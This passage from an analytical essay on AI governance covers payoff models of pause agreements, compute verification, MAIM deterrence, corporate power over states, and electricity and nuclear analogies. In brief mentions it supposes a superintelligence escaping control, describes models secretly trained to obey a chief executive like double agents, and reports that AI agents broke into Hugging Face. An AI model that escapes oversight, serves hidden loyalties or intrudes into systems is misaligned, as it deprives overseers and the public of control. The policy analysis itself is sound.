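If firm B pauses, firm A gets 5 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither firm is greedy or mistaken about the danger.

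Suppose an inspector catches a racing firm with probability q and imposes a penalty F, which lowers the expected payoff from racing by qF. If the rival pauses, racing yields 5 − qF, which is less than the 3 from pausing once qF exceeds 2. If the rival races, racing yields 1 − qF, which is less than the 0 from pausing once qF exceeds 1. So when qF exceeds 2, pausing is better whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 10, the inspector has to catch more than one in five racing firms. With a penalty of 4, the inspector has to catch more than half, and with a penalty of 2 or less, even perfect detection isn't enough.

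A weakly enforced agreement can reward whichever firm breaks it first. If qF is 1.5, for example, each firm does better by doing the opposite of its rival, so one races and gets 3.5 while the other pauses and gets nothing.

Verification doesn't have to be perfect if the penalty is large, but it has to avoid false alarms. If inspectors catch a cheating firm with probability q and wrongly punish a pausing firm with probability p, pausing is the better choice only when (q − p)F exceeds 2, where F is the penalty. With a penalty of 10 and a false-alarm rate of one in ten, inspectors would have to catch more than three cheats in ten instead of two. The prize for racing alone matters even more. If it were worth 50, qF would have to exceed 47 even with no false alarms. No penalty would deter a firm that expected superintelligence to put it beyond the reach of any court.

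Repeated play can sustain a pause without an inspector. Suppose the firms play every year, can see what the other did, and agree that one act of racing ends the pause for good. With these payoffs, pausing is worthwhile if each firm thinks the chance of another round is at least one in two. The threat of ending the pause doesn't deter racing if the first firm to win the race ends the game.

Barnett's scheme shows what raising q would require in practice. Governments would forbid training runs above a set amount of compute and move all large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, where devices would check that the chips weren't being used for forbidden training. He thinks this is feasible today because a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train. Once a model is trained, it can run on a few chips, so governments would have to monitor much smaller clusters. No one knows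 how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted.

The chance of detection also falls over time. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would need about 10²⁵ in two years at the slow rate and fewer than 3 × 10²² at the fast one. To keep the limit effective, governments would have to lower it repeatedly or restrict research too. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers regularly about their work, and notes that so few people can advance the frontier that a secret programme would have trouble recruiting them unnoticed. If AI could do the research, such a programme would no longer need to recruit them.

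In the Oxford model, information can make a race more dangerous, but verification concerns a different kind of information. Inspectors need to know whether a firm is training a forbidden model, which doesn't require telling rivals how good the firm's researchers are. Barnett would also have governments exchange updates on their internal AI capabilities, which in the Oxford model can increase the risk unless the two sides have already agreed to stop racing.

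### Nonproliferation or resilience

Pauses and training limits are forms of nonproliferation when their purpose is to keep dangerous capabilities in few hands. In a May 2026 reply to Thompson on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, Kapoor and Narayanan gave three criteria for when such a measure is "extraordinary". The first is that it restricts people because of harm that is anticipated but has not happened. The second is that it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose model a criminal misuses. The third is that it bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration. They think a measure needs more justification the more of these criteria it meets.

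The criteria separate proposals that people tend to lump together in public debate. An executive order forbidding the release of a model because criminals might use it would meet all three. An act of Congress banning superintelligence would also be precautionary but would go through the normal process. If the danger is that the AI itself escapes control, the developer is also directly responsible for it, so the second objection does not apply. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their essay mainly about misuse, where it applies much better.

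Barnett gives a reason for extraordinary intervention. If governments wait for evidence that a model is catastrophically dangerous, the evidence will come too late to be useful, because the model will already exist and they can't verify that its developer has deleted it. Thompson's worry about unforeseen abilities strengthens this case, since it is hard to prepare for a danger that nobody expects. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes justified, but ask where it would end. A government that wanted to stop capabilities from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to the best closed ones, and then do the same for the next powerful digital technology.

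Their alternative, resilience, has a precedent in computer security. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale that no human can match. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program unexpected inputs until something breaks. Anyone can download these tools, yet defenders have gained the most from them because they have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that security was worse in the internet's early years, when teenagers could knock major shopping sites offline. The precedent is encouraging but inexact, because a person using a fuzzer must still do most of the work of an attack, while an AI agent might do that work itself.

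In biology, they would put the defences at the steps that come after an attacker gets instructions from a model. The attacker still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and master skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can track dangerous materials and screen orders for synthetic genes whether or not the instructions came from AI.

Nonproliferation depends on a single barrier, so one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it everywhere at once. Resilience fails in one hospital or water company at a time, but it is harder to organise. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, while resilience needs money from the legislature and cooperation among many agencies and thousands of local bodies. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is bad at this, and they think that is why extraordinary measures look attractive.

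Delaying criminals' access to a model can also give defenders time to build resilience. Suppose hospitals need six months to fix the flaws that a new model can find, and restrictions keep the model from criminals for three. Hospitals that start work at once are exposed for only three months, while waiting until criminals have the model just postpones the full six months of exposure. For misuse, a few months of nonproliferation are therefore valuable mainly if defenders use them to fix flaws. Resilience offers much less protection against a superintelligence that has already escaped, which explains some of the disagreement between people who worry about criminals and people who worry about the AI itself.

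### Deterrence by sabotage

States have no inspector above them to penalise them, but they can threaten one another. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy based on such threats, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They assume that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could invent weapons fast enough to dominate its rivals, perhaps even nuclear powers. The rivals could not trust it to hold back, so they would threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. Each state would then have a reason not to pursue superintelligence alone.

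*Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that mutual deterrence has one advantage over a race because it slows both sides down. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that each side would answer a nuclear attack in kind. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that this comparison makes deterrence over AI look more workable than it is. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and it is unclear which step should provoke an attack. A state may not be able to tell how far its rival has got, and a damaged project can restart elsewhere. Sabotage could also start a war. In 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of attacking.

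In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that critics are wrong to judge the strategy by the standard of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but sabotage would come before the danger arrived, so it doesn't depend on surviving a first strike. They propose fully automated AI research as a red line. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact limits, since the United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. This is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

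The red line is useful only if other states have time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection from David Abecassis, who thinks automated research could produce superintelligence in days or weeks. They reply that most projections range from months to years. The estimates of research returns in the previous section fit the slower range better, but they concern faster software progress, which a company could achieve on chips it already owns, leaving no new construction for spies to photograph. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the strategy depends on states observing one another's progress, and that this is harder than the strategy's inventors acknowledge.

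Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, question whether the threat of sabotage would persuade a state to give up its project, since it would lose the project either way. Suppose, using the payoffs from the two-firm game, that sabotage only returns a racing state to the 3 it would have had if both had paused. Racing then gives it 5 if the sabotage fails and 3 if it works, so racing is never worse than pausing. If the sabotaged state also loses an investment worth 2, pausing becomes the better choice once sabotage works more than half the time. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

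*Against racing to AGI* warns that deterrence would rest on missiles alone if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But weaker security also makes it easier to steal a model, which would defeat nonproliferation.

Rehman's co-authors, Michael Mazarr and Karl Mueller, would rather make states less afraid of falling behind. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes discouraging conflict, by making the AI industry and its surroundings more resilient. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also written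 for RAND, suggests that countries subtract the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption when they count their gains from AI.

If Jackson is right, the payoff of 5 for racing alone may be too high. Suppose the expected harm from accidents lowers it to 2.5. A state then does better by pausing if it expects its rival to pause, though it still races if it expects its rival to race. In that case, governments would need to reassure each other more than threaten each other. Much of the argument over deterrence is therefore about whether the winner of an AI race would gain much.

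### When control succeeds

Whoever controls a sufficiently powerful AI may be hard to control. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that this could be true even if the AI does exactly what its owner wants. In her view, people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves against other AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. This is tolerable while several companies sell models of similar quality, and the leading companies are currently within a few months of one another.

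Automated research could turn that small gap in time into a large gap in ability. If progress became ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Every other AI might then be too weak to defend against the leader's, and the police and the army would depend on one supplier. Cotra writes that if the company had secretly trained the AI to obey its chief executive, the government would in effect be run by double agents. The company could also keep its best model private and use it to design weapons that threatened the US military.

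One objection is that a government would step in first. A reader of Cotra's essay replied that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* develops this view, arguing that governments care intensely about military power and can use their courts and police against a company's staff and buildings. They can begin with informal visits and tighten control later. The post's author disclaims any expertise in law and relied on chatbots for a list of usable statutes, so the legal details deserve little weight. They aren't needed for the post's practical point that a company could escape state control only by advancing too fast for officials to notice in time.

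Other objections concern the gap itself. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest, because progress may not jump suddenly, a rival may steal the model, and nuclear forces could probably still retaliate. These reasons apply equally well to a company. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power also applies, because a company with a brilliant weapon design would still need factories, materials and people willing to use the weapon. Cotra says that her argument depends heavily on how fast AI improves. These objections are convincing if progress is gradual, but if it is very fast, the most important one is that the company might not be able to turn its lead into physical force before someone intervened.

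Companies can also gain power over governments more slowly. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) describes a shift of economic and political power from states to technology firms that does not require superintelligence. Companies now produce nearly all the significant models, many states avoid regulating them for fear of losing an advantage, and government lawyers are often outmatched. *Silicon Sovereigns* compares the firms to the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of world trade and had its own army. But the British state eventually took over the company's rule of India in 1858, after decades of company power and a major rebellion.

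Cotra considers keeping several companies level, but a closer race would leave less time for safety. She prefers two other measures. Companies would have to sell outsiders any model they use internally, and they would have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with safeguards against secret changes. An outside body would check both. The sales rule would stop one company from keeping an advantage to itself, but it conflicts with nonproliferation because a company could not use a model that was too dangerous to sell. Training models to obey the law avoids that conflict, but it would not protect the public if the law stopped doing so.

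Government control has similar risks. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that such control could reduce the number of reckless or malicious developers, but could also concentrate power in dangerous hands and make the race between countries more hostile. *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, replies that the treaties they want would also stop governments from building superintelligence, and that banning one line of research would add little to the powers states already have.

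The first half of that reply is persuasive, because a ban that binds governments does not give them a superintelligence to misuse. The second half understates what enforcement could involve. Barnett's version includes limits on what researchers may study and inspections of military sites. According to the website, a ban today need not be invasive, since frontier training takes so many specialised chips, but in ten years a consumer laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development if chips and algorithms keep improving. Enforcing a ban at that point would mean monitoring far more homes and offices than enforcing one now.

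## The comparison with electricity and computers, checked against AI's adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy, partly by extrapolating from earlier technologies, of which electricity is the usual example. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because it kept improving, was used in almost every industry and became more valuable as people invented things to go with it. "The Dynamo and the Computer", a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, used the history of electric power to explain why computers had raised productivity so little. (A dynamo is an electric generator.) Writers on AI have since used the same argument.

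### Forty years from the power station to the payoff

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station in New York, the first commercial power station in the United States, began supplying customers on 4 September 1882, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Electricity was first used to drive factory machines the following year, according to Devine (1983), *From Shafts to Wires*. Most factories took much longer to switch. This table combines figures from Devine, David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, and David and Wright (1999), *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*.

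| Year | Electric share of US factory power | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | just under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12 percent between 1909 and 1919 and by 72 percent over the next ten years. David and Wright find the same acceleration in American manufacturing's total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together. It grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, so the cause was probably something most factories had in common.

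In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a metal shaft that ran the length of the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows alongside the shaft. The whole network turned all day, even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory.

Early adopters of electricity replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some moved to "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. Devine reports that this typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so even a factory at the top of both ranges saved less than 1 percent of its production costs.

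The large gains came from "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Without shafts overhead, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, install cranes and move one machine without stopping the others. They could also put up lighter, single-storey buildings. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

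Engineers therefore understood the benefits about twenty years before the gains appeared in national figures. Factory owners had good reasons to wait. Their old plants still worked, and David and Wright argue that replacing them didn't pay until the investment boom of the 1920s. Many owners added motors to their existing equipment, which increased their capital without much increasing their output. Power from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's 1990 paper, adds that architects and engineers had to learn to design the new factories one site at a time. Some owners kept their line shafts for decades, and Devine mentions a Maine shoe factory that ran its shafts from an electric motor until 1962.

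Electricity explains only part of the surge in productivity. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had more reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. According to the online summary, David linked about half of the acceleration in productivity to the spread of small electric motors.

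Arithmetic also helps explain the delay. David notes that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after more than half of output uses it. Suppose a new method halves the cost of production and spreads along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If D is the share of output that uses the new method, average cost is 1 − D/2 of the old cost, and productivity grows at a rate proportional to D(1 − D) / (1 − D/2). This rate peaks when D is 59 percent. At 5 percent, roughly electricity's share in 1899, the new method adds only a seventh as much to growth as at the peak.

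### The computer puzzle

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Total factor productivity in the United States grew by 1.45 percent a year from 1929 to 1966, but by only 0.04 percent a year from 1966 to 1989. Some economists blamed faulty statistics, and others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers. David thought businesses were in the middle of a long transition, as factories had been in 1900. Computers supplied about half a percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and nearly 14 percent in 1990.

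In David's account, the personal computer was like an electric motor that replaced a steam engine but left the shafts in place. Office workers could produce better-looking letters and reports with it, but it rarely changed how they worked together, and it created new chores such as maintaining files and fixing machines. Productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s, but it slowed again in the mid-2000s.

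The economist Jack Triplett objected that computers were getting cheaper so much faster than electricity had that the comparison was of little use. David disputed the figures, but he also replied that the pace of adoption depended on how hard it was to change everything around the new machine, not on price. This reply also applies to AI, which is getting cheaper to run much faster than electricity ever did, because a hospital that pays half as much for its AI model still has to decide which tasks to trust it with.

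David also warned against using the dynamo's history as a timetable. He had argued only that 1990 was too early to give up on computers, and he wrote that their spread did not guarantee a later surge in productivity. A timetable for AI would depend on the starting date. David's forty years run from the first power stations to the early 1920s. The same interval for AI would end in 2062 if counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, or in 2026 if counted from 1986, when backpropagation became widely known.

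### Which countries gain

If a technology pays off only after years of reorganisation, inventing it first may matter less than spreading it widely. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) apply this idea to military strength. They argue that a general-purpose technology improves an army in many small ways and makes the industries that supply the army more productive. The largest effects take decades, and countries with a broad base of companies and engineers who know the technology gain most.

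Their main evidence is a comparison of Britain and Russia. Russian forces pioneered radio jamming in 1904, during the war with Japan, and the Russian military trained scientists and promoted a domestic electrical industry. But Russia had few skilled electrical workers and imported critical components. At the battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Russians also lacked the skill to encrypt their radio messages properly, so the Germans knew the Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men. Britain had a much stronger electrical industry, and its navy tracked German ships by their radio signals and broke their codes.

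Russia might have failed because it was poor or badly organised. To check this, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which navies adopted in the same period but which had few civilian uses. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines than in electrical equipment. The check is imperfect, because Russian submarines also depended on German engines, and one pair of countries cannot establish a general rule. Electricity's effect on productivity is also less settled than the American figures suggest. Ding and Dafoe cite a study of five industrial countries that questions the effect and later patent-based research that supports it.

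Armed forces can be slow to change even when the technology works. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Experts also struggled to predict which uses would matter. In 1904 the naval inventor Bradley Fiske, who did more than almost anyone to electrify the American fleet, wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

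The theory implies that AI will favour countries with many competent engineers over countries with a few star researchers. Ding and Dafoe count from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s and think the largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. If they are right, a lead of a few months in building the best model matters little, and there is much less reason to race.

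However, a general-purpose technology can produce a weapon long before it transforms an army. Russia had no strong electrical industry, yet it jammed Japanese radio only 16 years after Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves. Hacking by AI agents could spread in the same way. AI might also supply some of the engineering skill that a country lacks, which electrical machines could not do for Russia. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that autonomy makes some AI systems different from electricity. Their theory is therefore a better guide to which countries will gain most in the long run than to when AI will first change a war.

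### How far AI has spread

The US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent of American businesses were using AI between December 2025 and early May 2026. TechInformed, drawing on a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts the share at just over 21 percent for the second quarter of 2026. Six months earlier, businesses had predicted just over 20 percent. In 2023 they were too optimistic, expecting the share to grow by more than a quarter in six months when it grew by 14 percent. Managers now seem to predict their AI adoption fairly accurately, at least six months ahead.

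Older figures from the same survey are not comparable with current ones because the question changed. Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). An office that uses a chatbot only for its accounts might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Dror Poleg, who charts the data, warns against treating the jump between the old and new figures as growth. But adoption was already rising quickly before the change. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that it grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025.

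The share also depends on whether one counts firms or people. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, find that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms employed 32 percent of all employees, so they were on average about twice as large as firms that didn't use it. In a separate survey that Allen cites, 41 percent of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Some of the difference may come from employees who use chatbots without their managers knowing.

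If AI adoption follows an S-shaped curve that passed 18 percent of firms at the end of 2025 and 21 percent in the spring of 2026, half of firms would be using AI by about 2029. American factories took more than a decade to raise electricity's share of their power from about a fifth to half. Two survey results are too few for a forecast, but on this measure AI is spreading several times faster than electricity did.

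The measure overstates AI's adoption relative to electricity's, though, because it ignores how intensively a firm uses AI. Historians of electricity measured horsepower, while the Census survey is more like asking factory owners in 1905 whether they had an electric motor anywhere in the building. A company where one manager drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one whose AI agents answer every customer. A closer equivalent to horsepower would be the share of all work that AI does. If AI did 5 percent of the work in the firms that use it, it would do only 1.6 percent of the work in the whole economy, a level that factory electrification reached in the 1890s.

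AI use at this level would barely affect productivity statistics even if AI worked very well. Suppose it halves the time needed for a tenth of the work in firms that employ 32 percent of workers. That saves 5 percent of the hours in those firms and 1.6 percent of hours across the economy. Spread over three years, the saving adds about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which ordinary economic fluctuations can easily hide. Productivity in American manufacturing grew by about ten times as much each year in the 1920s. Spending on data centres could lower total factor productivity for a while, just as American factories added capital faster than output before 1919.

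### Fewer jobs for young workers

AI's effect on employment is easier to see, because researchers can compare jobs that AI can do with jobs that it can't. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP that cover millions of American workers up to June 2026. It found no evidence of widespread job losses. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025.

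The 19 percent figure compares employment in exposed and less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that a fifth of these young people lost their jobs. If each group of occupations employs 100 young people, and ten who would have taken an exposed job take a less exposed one instead, the totals become 90 and 110. That is a gap of 18 percent, although everyone is still working. Young people may still be worse off if they trained for one career and had to settle for another. Employers may be worse off too, since today's beginners are the experienced workers they will need in ten years.

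A bigger problem is deciding how much of the gap AI caused. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year, so few employers could have changed their hiring because of it before 2023. Interest rates were already rising, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Those causes explain less convincingly why the gap was still widening in 2026.

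French data show a similar pattern. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) finds that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. This is consistent with employers keeping their staff and hiring fewer beginners.

The Canadian evidence is less clear. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reports in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Young people's hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI must explain part of the decline. This is compatible with the American study, which measures the difference between exposed and less exposed jobs.

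Together, the studies support a modest effect on who gets hired and rule out mass unemployment from AI up to mid-2026. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect roughly this, but so would their critics if AI cannot yet do most jobs from start to finish.

### Software rebuilt in days

The comparison with electricity works least well for software. According to the online summary, David himself thought computers might meet more inertia than dynamos had. Owners have to replace steam engines when they wear out, but a company's data and procedures don't wear out, so nothing forces the company to redesign them. Old software doesn't wear out either, and companies often keep it for decades because rewriting it is expensive and risky.

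AI agents have made rewriting software much faster. In 2026 Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a program developers use to run JavaScript code, from one programming language to another. The old version had about 535,000 lines, and according to Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the job took 11 days with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than anyone could read carefully.

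GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, used AI to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. By that estimate, AI made the rebuild three to seven times as fast.

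Both jobs suited AI unusually well. When a team moves a program to a new language, the old version shows what the new one has to do, so software can check much of the result. Few other reorganisations have such an exact definition of success. The engineers also work at the front of the AI industry, since Anthropic owns Bun and Copilot is an AI product. They didn't have to persuade a sceptical workforce or a regulator.

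A rewrite replaces the software without changing the work around it, much as the early motors replaced machinery without changing how factories worked. If a hospital rewrote its records system in two weeks, its doctors would still have to learn it, and its managers would still have to decide whether to rely on it. But the rewrites do remove one of David's main causes of delay, the wait for old equipment to become worth replacing. Factory owners waited decades, while GitHub replaced a large program for less than many companies pay one senior engineer in a year. Firms whose main equipment is software could therefore reorganise much faster than factories did, if their staff and customers can keep up.

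### Ordinary adoption and abrupt change

The technology scholar Lee Vinsel thinks that people are adopting generative AI in an entirely normal way. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk to historians that he published in November in his newsletter, How to Think About Technology, he describes adoption as a social process. Information about a new tool spreads, hype encourages people to experiment, and early adopters show others what it can do. Most people wait until its usefulness is obvious. People eventually trust their own experience more than the hype, and they stop using whatever doesn't work for them.

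Vinsel says historians already know that AI is useful for their research, and stresses that they found out in the usual way, by watching colleagues and trying it themselves. The Census figures fit his account well. Adoption is rising steadily, large firms are ahead of small ones, and managers can predict their own use six months ahead. He also recognizes that some employees use AI because their bosses make them, and in those cases he treats the manager as the adopter.

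Some of AI's most important effects don't depend on the people he describes, though his account of them is convincing. Automating AI research would require adoption only by the few companies that build AI, and a cyberattack needs only one adopter. The share of businesses using AI did not change when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Adoption surveys measure how many people have found a use for AI, not how much damage the most capable agents could do.

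The figures also lag. The payroll data end in June 2026 and reflect decisions that employers made earlier. A survey can't detect a capability that appeared last month, and productivity statistics may take years to reflect it.

Growth that has been slow so far may still speed up. By 1919, electricity's effect on factory productivity had been disappointing for nearly four decades, but the next ten years brought the fastest productivity growth on record. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks much the same whether the steep part is two years away or twenty.

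Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes a test: AI is following the pattern of earlier technologies if labour markets, schools and the law adapt to it within years, and breaking from that pattern if it overwhelms them within months. The employment figures up to June 2026 clearly fit the earlier pattern. But this test can detect a break only after it has begun. Earlier signs are more likely to come from companies outside the technology industry. If insurers and hospitals begin to reorganise their work anywhere near as fast as GitHub rebuilt its software, electricity will no longer be a useful guide to how long the rest of the economy will take to do the same.

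## The comparison with nuclear weapons, encryption and genetic engineering

Writers on AI turn to nuclear weapons, encryption software and genetic engineering for evidence on whether a state can restrict a technology that people want. Governments or scientists tried to restrict each of these, with very different results. Electricity is a poor guide to this question because it spread as fast as people could use it, and no government tried hard to stop people from getting motors.

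### An offer to give up the bomb

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government offered to give them up on certain conditions. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* describes the scheme, which was drafted by a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a government power company. A United Nations authority would own every mine, refinery and factory that produced fissionable material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. It would also do the dangerous research and supply fuel to national power plants. Any country with its own uranium plant would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to judge whether the plant was peaceful. *Silicon Sovereigns* recounts that internationalists had earlier held similar hopes for aviation, including an international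 air force.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, added two conditions. No country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The second condition would have required the Soviet Union to stop its own programme while its rival was still armed. The Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first, which would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. The talks stalled within months, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

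*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports several explanations for the failure, including Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. One study it reviews, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. An American proposal to halt AI training while American companies are ahead would raise the same suspicion in China.

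The United States tried to keep its monopoly on nuclear weapons through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put all fissionable material under a federal commission and banned exchanges with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy. But Soviet spies had already obtained the bomb's design. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord sees this as a warning to AI developers who plan to leave most safety work until just before they build a very powerful model. Ord expects the key ideas to leak even if security is as tight as it was at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, so rivals would be close behind and developers would have little time left for safety work.

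### Nine nuclear powers instead of twenty-five

When a reporter asked in March 1963 whether he still hoped for a ban on nuclear tests, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25 nuclear powers. There are now nine, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). South Africa also built bombs but dismantled them.

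Kennedy's numbers were conditional, though people often cite them as a failed prediction. He was arguing for a treaty at the time, and said this would happen "unless we are successful". The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban that August, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed in 1968. The current total of nine nuclear-armed states could mean that Kennedy exaggerated the danger or that the efforts he called for helped to avert it.

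Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how the treaty sets out the commitments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries keep them.

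A country declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they find. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes a year, a measurement error of 1 percent comes to 80 kilograms, or enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and surprise visits. They can still miss undeclared sites, as in Iraq, whose secret weapons programme was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then gained wider rights of access, but only in countries that agree to them.

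Partial control of nuclear weapons was possible mainly because bomb material is hard to make. The uranium isotope that a bomb needs makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium, and weapons designers want uranium that contains about 90 percent of it. The isotopes are chemically identical and differ in weight by about 1 percent, so separating them usually takes thousands of centrifuges. The alternative, plutonium, requires a reactor and a plant to process the used fuel. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that reactors, centrifuges and scientists are relatively easy to notice when they cross borders.

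There were also few civilian customers to object to strict nuclear controls. The main ones are power companies, which can buy reactor fuel without enriching uranium. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so these controls inconvenience far fewer businesses than similar controls on computers would.

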